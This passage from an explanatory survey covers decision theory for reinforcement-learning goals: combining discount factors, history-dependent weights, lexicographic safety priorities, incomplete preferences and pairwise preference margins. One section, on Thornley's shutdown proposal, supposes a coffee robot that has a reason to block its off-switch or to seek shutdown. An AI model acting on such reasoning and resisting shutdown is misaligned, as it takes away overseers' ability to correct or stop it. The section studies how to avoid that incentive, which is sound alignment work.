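- *vNM*: each individual ranking and the combined ranking satisfy the vNM axioms.
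- *Dynamic consistency*: each individual ranking and the combined ranking agree before and after a step.
- *Pareto indifference*: if every individual is indifferent between two options, so is the combined ranking.
- *Technical conditions*: the method must work for any individual rankings that satisfy the first two axioms, and each individual must be able to affect the result.

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem implies that, under the first and third axioms, the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values plus a constant. The weights are the same in every state.

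Take two plans that start with the same action. Let A and B be the differences between the plans' values to Ann and to Ben, respectively, after that action. With weights v and w, the difference in combined value before the action is 0.5vA + 0.9wB. Dynamic consistency requires this to equal γ(vA + wB), where γ is the combined ranking's own discount factor for the action. If Ben is indifferent between the plans and Ann is not, then B = 0 and γ must be 0.5. If Ann is indifferent and Ben is not, γ must be 0.9. One can construct both kinds of pair by mixing policies until either person is indifferent, so the axioms contradict each other.

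Letting the discount factor vary between states and actions does not remove the contradiction, because it arises within a single action. If Ann and Ben had the same discount factor for every action, the weighted sum would have an ordinary Markov reward. Pitis considers whether there is one correct discount factor that a designer should use for everyone, but leaves the question open.

### One extra number per objective

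Pitis solves the problem by letting the weights depend on the past. Each step multiplies each individual's weight by their discount factor. If Ann and Ben start with weights of 1, their weights after one step are 0.5 and 0.9. The robot then compares 10 × 0.5 = 5 with 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 and helps Ben, as planned.

The same change stops the agent from procrastinating. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work on the second day.

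This solution drops the assumption that made the weights constant. Harsanyi's theorem requires comparisons between prospects that start in different states. Pitis justified these comparisons in 2019 with the veil of ignorance, but he argues that this justification no longer applies if preferences depend on the past. One can then apply the theorem separately after each history, with different weights each time.

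The agent can keep one number for each objective instead of storing the whole history. At each step, it multiplies each number by that objective's discount factor divided by γ. The axioms do not determine γ, and changing it scales all the weights by the same factor. With γ = 0.9, Ben's number stays at 1 and Ann's is (5/9)ⁿ after n steps, so the agent only needs to count steps. If the discount factors depend on states and actions, the numbers also depend on which states and actions occurred.

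Someone with hyperbolic discounting also needs no memory beyond a step counter to stick to her original weights. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that without a rule such as sticking to the original weights, it is unclear what "the best policy" means. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that a learning method whose policy could change over time reached high returns faster than a time-inconsistent baseline.

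### How long the first plan should bind

Keeping to the original plan disadvantages Ann. After ten steps, Ben's weight is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times hers, so the robot would give Ben something worth 1 rather than give Ann something worth 300. Ann agreed to this at the start, when she cared little about step 10, but she may regret it when step 10 arrives.

Pitis calls this a dictatorship of the first period and objects that a generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' preferences. He proposes a compromise called *historical discounting*. At each step, the new weight is η times the weight that consistency requires plus (1 − η) times the original weight, where η is between 0 and 1. The table shows Ann's weight when Ben's is 1 and γ = 0.9.

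| Steps | Full consistency (η = 1) | Historical discounting (η = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

Ann's weight now settles at 0.2 instead of approaching 0. The robot may sometimes depart from its first plan, but mostly in the distant future, which matters little to the first planner.

Pitis tested the rule on a version of the work example in which the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. With η = 0.9, the best course is to play once, work for 14 steps and then play on every tenth step. This is worth 3.105 to the first planner, out of a possible 3.2. With η = 0, the agent plays for the first five steps, which lowers the value to 2.635.

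The compromise has a weakness, however, because the arbitrary choice of γ now affects decisions. Under full consistency, γ changes both weights in the same proportion and cancels out, but historical discounting adds back a fixed amount of the original weights, so γ no longer cancels. With γ = 1 instead of 0.9, Ann's weight would settle at about 0.35 of Ben's, not 0.2. Pitis says choosing γ is a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

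### Preferences that depend on the whole history

In these examples, we knew what the agent had to remember. Haskell starts from arbitrary history-dependent preferences and derives the memory from them. In his model, a person chooses an amount to consume in each of finitely many periods. The preferences rank pairs of a history and a plan, so they can compare the same plan after a traumatic past and after a happy one. He assumes six axioms:

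- *Weak order*: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- *Continuity*: small changes to a history or plan do not cause jumps in the ranking.
- *Dynamic consistency*: if one plan is at least as good as another in every possible next state, it is at least as good beforehand.
- *Terminal compatibility*: the ranking in the last period agrees with a given value for each complete history.
- *Compensated monotonicity*: consuming more today is strictly better if the future is equally good either way.
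- *Weak separability*: today's consumption does not affect the ranking of risky futures, provided their utilities stay the same.

He also assumes that every risky future is exactly as good as some future with the same utility in every next state. Utility then has the form

U(h, plan) = W(h, consumption today, M(h, utilities tomorrow)).

M reduces the utilities in the possible next states to one number, and W combines that number with today's consumption. Both may depend on the history h. The axioms do not include independence, so M need not be an expected value. For example, it can be the lowest expected value across several possible probability distributions.

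Haskell's smallest sufficient memory can replace h in both functions, but enlarging the state this way does not always produce a reward. It does so only if M is an expected value and W has the form r + γv, where v is the number M returns, and r and γ depend only on the enlarged state and today's consumption.

Habit is one of Haskell's examples. Suppose the colleague's enjoyment depends on how far today's cups exceed a habit level, and each day the new level is the average of the old level and that day's cups. Starting from a level of 1, three cups followed by none bring the level to 2 and then back to 1. One cup on each day keeps it at 1. Any plan for the following days has the same value to the colleague after either history, so the memory only has to store the habit level.

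Compensated monotonicity rules out the preferences of the colleague for whom only the first coffee counts, because having a second coffee is not strictly better than not having one. Haskell's planning method can still handle such goals if the designer specifies the memory, W and M directly. The memory covers only what matters to preferences, so if the kitchen can run out of coffee beans, the state used for planning must also record how many are left.

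### The smallest state, and whether enlarging it makes the hypothesis empty

Pitis had already described in 2019 how to construct a sufficient state. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same state of the environment and lead to the same ranking of all later policies. For the colleague who likes biscuits and one coffee, this gives exactly the two values of the flag, however many biscuits there have been.

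The construction can produce infinitely many states. For Ann and Ben under full consistency, the ratio of the weights is different after every step, so each step needs its own state and no finite automaton is enough for an endless task. Pitis notes that there may be uncountably many states even when the environment has finitely many. That can happen only if there are uncountably many actions, such as pouring any amount of coffee. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, there are only countably many finite histories, so the construction produces at most countably many states.

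One could object that the reward hypothesis becomes trivial if the state can be the whole history, because every goal that satisfies the vNM axioms then has a Markov reward.

This objection is correct if the designer may choose any state at all. The remaining claim is about how little memory a goal needs. The table counts the values the memory must be able to take during the first ten steps if there are two possible transitions at each step and the task continues for at least ten more steps.

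| Goal | What the state must record | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Every coffee is worth the same | Nothing | 1 |
| Only the first coffee counts | Whether there has been one | 2 |
| The sum of Ann's and Ben's discounted values | The number of steps so far | 11 |
| An unrelated utility for every history | The whole history | 2,047 |

A reward is no simpler than a list of utilities for the last goal, but it is much simpler for the others, and the difference grows with the length of the task.

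Counting the numbers an agent stores can be misleading, because one number can encode a whole history. If the colleague has either one cup or none each day, the habit level after ten days can take 1,024 values, one for each history. But the robot doesn't need to know the level exactly. Today's cup adds 0.5 to it, and a cup from ten days earlier adds only about 0.0005. If the robot rounds the level to the nearest hundredth every day, the error never exceeds 0.01, and about a hundred values are enough however long the task lasts.

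## 1954 to 2026: Goals that violate continuity, completeness or transitivity

Someone who puts one aim ahead of all others violates continuity, someone who cannot compare two options violates completeness, and someone whose preferences run in a circle violates transitivity. No single utility function represents any of these preferences, however much information the state includes.

### Utilities with several components

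McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, repeat a common example against continuity. Someone with a comfortable life can take a gamble that will almost certainly pay a dollar but could end with them being tortured to death. Refusing the gamble at every nonzero chance of torture seems reasonable, but it violates continuity.

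In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying the three vNM axioms other than continuity still rank lotteries by expected utility, but each utility is a vector, or list of numbers. Lexicographic order compares these vectors by their first components and uses later components only to break exact ties. Adding any multiple of the first component to the second therefore doesn't change the ranking.

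Shakerinava and colleagues, who applied the theorem to reinforcement learning in 2025, state it with finitely many components. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, notes that a finite number is guaranteed to be enough only if the set of lotteries has finite dimension, which here means finitely many histories. For example, if any extra chance of a longer run of deliveries, however small, outweighs all differences in the chances of shorter runs, each of the infinitely many possible lengths needs its own component.

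### Putting safety first

Shakerinava and colleagues looked for a condition that gives exactly two components. Their *Safety First* axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any lottery that could produce it is worse than every lottery that could not. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes.

Let the bad outcome be the office robot scalding someone, and compare two plans.

| Plan | Chance of safety | Cups if safe | Utility |
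|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.999 | 1 | (−0.001, 0.999) |
| Fast | 0.998 | 1,000,000 | (−0.002, 998,000) |

Both plans carry at least a 0.001 chance of scalding, and independence lets us remove this shared part. The rest of the slow plan is safe, but the rest of the fast plan still carries about a 0.001 chance of scalding. By Safety First, the slow plan is therefore better, however many cups the fast plan makes. If the plans were equally risky, removing the shared risk would leave only the safe parts, and the plan with more cups would be better.

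The first component of the utility is the chance of safety minus 1. The second is the expected number of cups, where cups count only if nobody gets scalded.

An ordinary reward could subtract a penalty for each scalding. To favour the slow plan here, the penalty would have to exceed about 998 million cups, and a large enough increase in the fast plan's cups would reverse the ranking again. But a finite penalty can be enough for one known task. If the robot can deliver at most ten cups, and the risks of any two of its policies are either equal or at least 0.001 apart, a penalty above 10,000 always ranks the safer policy higher. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

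*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) had already proved a mirror image of this result, in which any chance of an infinitely good outcome outweighs everything below it. One of its examples is Pascal's wager, where the infinitely good outcome is salvation.

The obvious objection to absolute priorities is that nobody lives by them. People cross a busy road to save a dollar, although crossing slightly raises their chance of being killed. The person who refuses the torture gamble may just find it hard to imagine a chance of one in a trillion. A robot that gave safety absolute priority would never leave the kitchen if staying there were perfectly safe. Even if nothing were perfectly safe, it could usually reduce the risk a little by walking more slowly, so two options would rarely be equally safe and coffee would hardly ever affect its choice. Shakerinava and colleagues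 say that lexicographic goals suit only aims that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon.

Softening the priority by ignoring small differences in risk, say up to 0.001, violates transitivity. A plan with two cups and a risk of 0.001 then beats a plan with one cup and no risk, and a plan with three cups and a risk of 0.002 beats the two-cup plan. But the one-cup plan beats the three-cup plan, because their risks differ by 0.002, which is too much to ignore.

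### Vector rewards and matrix discounts

Shakerinava and colleagues add their revised memorylessness axiom, which allows for terminal events. The affine step works as before, except that Hausner's theorem now supplies the uniqueness result. It gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is a vector and Γ(t) is a matrix. The matrix has zeros above its diagonal and positive numbers on it, or is zero for terminal events. Here too, the number of components may have to be infinite.

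Under Safety First, the unsafe event ends everything and has reward (−1, 0). Any transition that doesn't end the history has reward (0, r) and a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (r, γ). Multiplying this out gives

- first component: u₁(h)
- second component: (1 + u₁(h)) × r + γu₂(h).

The factor 1 + u₁(h) is the chance of staying safe afterwards, so a cup counts only if no scalding follows. Suppose γ = 1 and the robot must at some point take a 10% risk of scalding someone. Delivering a cup before taking the risk gives a utility of (−0.1, 0.9 × 1). Delivering it afterwards, if nobody has been scalded, also gives (−0.1, 0.9). With a diagonal matrix, which earlier work on lexicographic reinforcement learning usually assumed, delivering first would score 1 in the second component and so rank higher.

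The 1 in the corner of the matrix means that a scalding is equally bad whenever it happens. If that number were smaller, postponing the scalding would be an improvement.

### When a best policy exists

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many states and actions and every diagonal entry is below 1, some stationary, deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Constrained decision processes have no such guarantee. In their proof, they keep only the actions in each state that are best for the first component, then choose among those using the second, and so on. All the remaining policies have the same first component, so its effect on the second is a fixed amount that they can add to the reward.

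Safety First doesn't meet the condition because its first diagonal entry is exactly 1. The conclusion still holds if every γ is below 1. A robot whose actions never raise its lowest achievable risk will achieve that risk, so the first step of the proof still works.

For other goals, the condition matters. Suppose the first priority is to deliver a cup eventually, without discounting, and the second is to rest, where each wait earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Waiting ten steps before delivering is worth (1, 6.51), and waiting twenty is worth (1, 8.78). Waiting one more step before delivering is always better, but waiting forever is worth only (0, 10), so there is no best policy.

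The guarantee doesn't extend to games either. Fishburn, in *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, showed that a finite game between two opponents may have no equilibrium if utilities are lexicographic. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match and the second if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. Suppose the first player also likes showing heads, but only as a tie-breaker. Against an opponent who chooses with equal probability, she always shows heads, and the opponent can then win by always showing tails. With ordinary utilities, the opponent could make her indifferent between heads and tails again by changing the probabilities slightly, but here any change affects her chance of winning, which always outweighs her preference for heads.

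### Indifference and having no preference

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted the completeness axiom, calling it "very dubious" as an idealization (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) found the axiom hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose.

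Abel and colleagues raise the same doubt in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Happiness and justice may be impossible to compare, and walking on the beach and eating breakfast may have no common measure. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. A reward gives every experience a number on one scale, so it cannot express a goal that leaves two experiences unranked.

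A person who can't choose between the walk and the breakfast may be indifferent, or she may not rank them at all. The small-improvement test distinguishes the two cases by adding a dollar to the walk, given that she prefers the walk with the dollar to the walk without it. If she was indifferent, she must now prefer the walk with the dollar to the breakfast. If she still can't choose, she didn't rank the original walk and the breakfast at all.

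### Sets of utilities

Aumann looked for a single utility function that agrees with every preference a person does have. If she strictly prefers one lottery to another, it must have a higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, their expected utilities must be equal. He published a correction in 1964 because one of his theorems was false as stated. According to the correction, the theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences or if a stronger continuity condition replaces the original one.

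Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, point out that a single utility function cannot recover incomplete preferences, because it also ranks the pairs that the person leaves unranked. They instead use a set of utility functions, where lottery A is at least as good as lottery B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. They prove that such a set exists if the preferences are transitive, satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity, and cover lotteries over a compact space of outcomes.

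Suppose the colleague values coffee and quiet, each scored from 0 to 1, and can't trade one against the other. One morning scores 0.8 for coffee and 0.2 for quiet. A gamble gives (1, 1) with probability p and (0, 0) otherwise. If the colleague's preferences were complete, the gamble and the morning would break even at a single value of p. Instead, the colleague prefers the gamble if p is at least 0.8, prefers the morning if p is at most 0.2, and can't rank the two in between.

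The usual continuity axiom requires a break-even point, so it fails too. McCarthy and colleagues use a version that requires only that if a comparison holds at probabilities ever closer to some p, it also holds at p. They prove that this is enough to represent the preferences with a set of utilities if the lotteries have countable dimension, but not in general. Histories can be arbitrarily long, so they don't naturally form a compact space. But a finite set of possible transitions produces only countably many histories, so the theorem covers lotteries that each involve finitely many histories.

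A reward can still guide the robot. If the robot maximizes the sum of coffee and quiet, no available plan is better by the colleague's standards than the one it chooses. But the sum trades coffee for quiet at a fixed rate that the colleague never endorsed.

Giving up completeness also avoids the problem of Ann and Ben, whose preferences could not be combined into a single Markov reward because their discount factors differ. Suppose the robot ranks one plan above another only if the first is at least as good for both of them and better for one. This ranking satisfies independence and is dynamically consistent, and it uses two Markov rewards with two discount factors. But the robot can't use it to decide whom to help when their interests conflict.

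### Unranked outcomes inside gambles

When a set of utilities represents preferences, a gamble can be better than a sure outcome even though none of the gamble's possible outcomes is. Suppose a fair coin decides between a morning that scores (3, 0) for coffee and quiet and one that scores (0, 3). The average is (1.5, 1.5), so the toss is strictly better than a certain (1, 1), although neither (3, 0) nor (0, 3) is. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes an axiom that forbids this by requiring that, if one lottery is better than another, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. He proves that this axiom conflicts with independence for incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options.

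A second puzzle is called opaque sweetening. One ticket gives the walk on heads and breakfast on tails. The other swaps the two prizes and adds a dollar either way. The second ticket offers the same chances of better prizes, so every utility function in the set favours it. But however the coin lands, the person has no preference between what the two tickets give, so choosing the first also seems permissible. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that she must prefer the second ticket.

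### Money pumps for incomplete preferences

Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments*, and finds less support of this kind for continuity.

The argument for completeness uses the small improvement. Someone who has the walk with the dollar can permissibly swap it for breakfast, and then swap breakfast for the walk without the dollar, because she has no preference between the options in either swap. She ends up with the same walk and one dollar less.

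Someone with incomplete preferences may make two trades that leave her worse off, but unlike someone with cyclical preferences, she doesn't have to make either one. To argue that this possible loss makes her irrational, Gustafsson adds principles of precaution. Roughly, a rational person avoids a situation in which she might permissibly make herself worse off, if entering it cannot make her better off. A natural reply is that she can decline the second trade.

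Petersen (2023) develops this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, against John Wentworth and David Lorell's argument that agents with incomplete preferences play strictly dominated strategies. If the agent compares whole plans at the start, rules out any plan that is worse than another, and follows one of the rest, she can keep the walk with the dollar, or swap it for breakfast and stop. She never swaps twice, because that is worse than not swapping at all.

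This rule makes her choices depend on the past, even though her preferences do not. She may swap breakfast for the plain walk if she began with breakfast, but not if she gave up the walk with the dollar. Philosophers call sticking to a plan in this way resolute choice, and Gustafsson argues against it. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* counters that the pump works only on agents who treat each trade as their last.

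Another worry, known as trammelling, is that each refused trade makes the agent act as if she preferred what she has. After enough trades, she might behave as if her preferences were complete. A commenter on Petersen's article objects that his rule only moves trammelling to the first step, when the agent settles on a plan.

### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Petersen's article supports a 2023 proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wanted to describe a capable agent that lets people switch it off. Suppose a button would end the robot's work after three cups instead of seven. A robot that prefers seven cups has a reason to stop anyone from pressing it.

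If the robot is exactly indifferent between the short run with three cups and the long run with seven, and still prefers more cups to fewer, it must prefer a short run with four cups to a long run with seven. It then has a reason to get itself switched off. Thornley's agent instead has no preference between runs of different lengths, and adding a few cups to one of them doesn't change that. It still prefers more cups when two runs have the same length, so it has a reason to work.

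But having no preference for blocking the button doesn't give the robot a reason to leave it alone. It needs a further rule, such as comparing options separately for each length of run. If blocking loses the robot a cup whether or not it succeeds, the robot is worse off at every length and won't do it. No set of utilities can express this rule, because a robot maximizing any utility function that increases with the number of cups will sometimes give up a cup to change the chance that the button is pressed. The rule therefore violates independence or continuity.

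### Preferences over pairs

Cyclical preferences can arise naturally when several features matter. Suppose the robot can deliver coffee in three ways and, between any two, the colleague prefers the one that is better on at least two of three features.

| Way of delivering | Heat | Speed | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on speed and quiet, C beats B on heat and quiet, and A beats C on heat and speed. The same cycle arises if three colleagues each care about a different feature and decide by majority vote, which is an instance of Condorcet's paradox.

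*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward with a *preference margin*, a number M(x, y) that measures how strongly transition x is preferred to transition y. Each transition here consists of a state and an action. Swapping the two transitions changes the margin's sign, so M(y, x) = −M(x, y). A reward r gives the margin M(x, y) = r(x) − r(y), which implies that M(x, z) = M(x, y) + M(y, z). Suppose each win in the example has a margin of 1. Since B beats A and A beats C, a reward would make B beat C by 2, but B loses to C by 1.

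They call an environment with such a margin a Markov decision contest. To compare two policies, one averages the margin between a random transition from the first policy's endless run and a random transition from the second's. A policy is optimal if its average margin against every other policy is at least 0.

Choosing each way a third of the time is optimal. Against A, for example, this policy ties when it chooses A, wins when it chooses B and loses when it chooses C, for an average of 0. Always delivering the same way is not optimal, because another way beats it.

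These preferences also violate independence. B beats A, but if we mix each half-and-half with C, the mixture containing A beats the one containing B by 1/4.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some stationary policy is optimal, even among policies that can use the whole history, though it may need to randomize. They assume that under every deterministic stationary policy the agent eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. Each policy then has a list of long-run frequencies, one per transition, and stationary policies can produce every achievable list. Comparing policies becomes a game in which two players each choose a list. The game is symmetric, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player has a choice that at least ties on average against any choice by the opponent.

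Finding an optimal policy takes a linear program of moderate size. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 deterministic stationary policies, but the program needs only 41 variables.

For larger problems, they propose Hedged Policy Iteration. In each round, the algorithm gives every transition a temporary reward equal to its average margin against the agent's current behaviour. It uses these rewards to estimate the long-run value of each action, then makes the better actions more likely. After the last round, it returns a policy that matches the average behaviour over all rounds. The gap to an optimal policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds.

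They tested a deep-learning version on 13 simulated robot-control tasks, most lasting up to 2,048 steps. Eleven tasks used margins derived from ordinary rewards, and two used cyclical preferences. Overall, the algorithm learned more efficiently than Self-Play Preference Optimization, an earlier method for pairwise preferences. On 12 of the 13 tasks, its confidence interval was above the earlier method's or overlapped it, so it was clearly worse on only one task but not necessarily better on the other 12.

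The temporary reward is an ordinary Markov reward, so standard methods can estimate its values. But it changes with the agent's behaviour, as in the game that Zahavy and colleagues use for convex goals. Once the robot uses A, B and C equally often, all three earn a reward of 0, so that reward gives the robot no incentive to keep mixing them.
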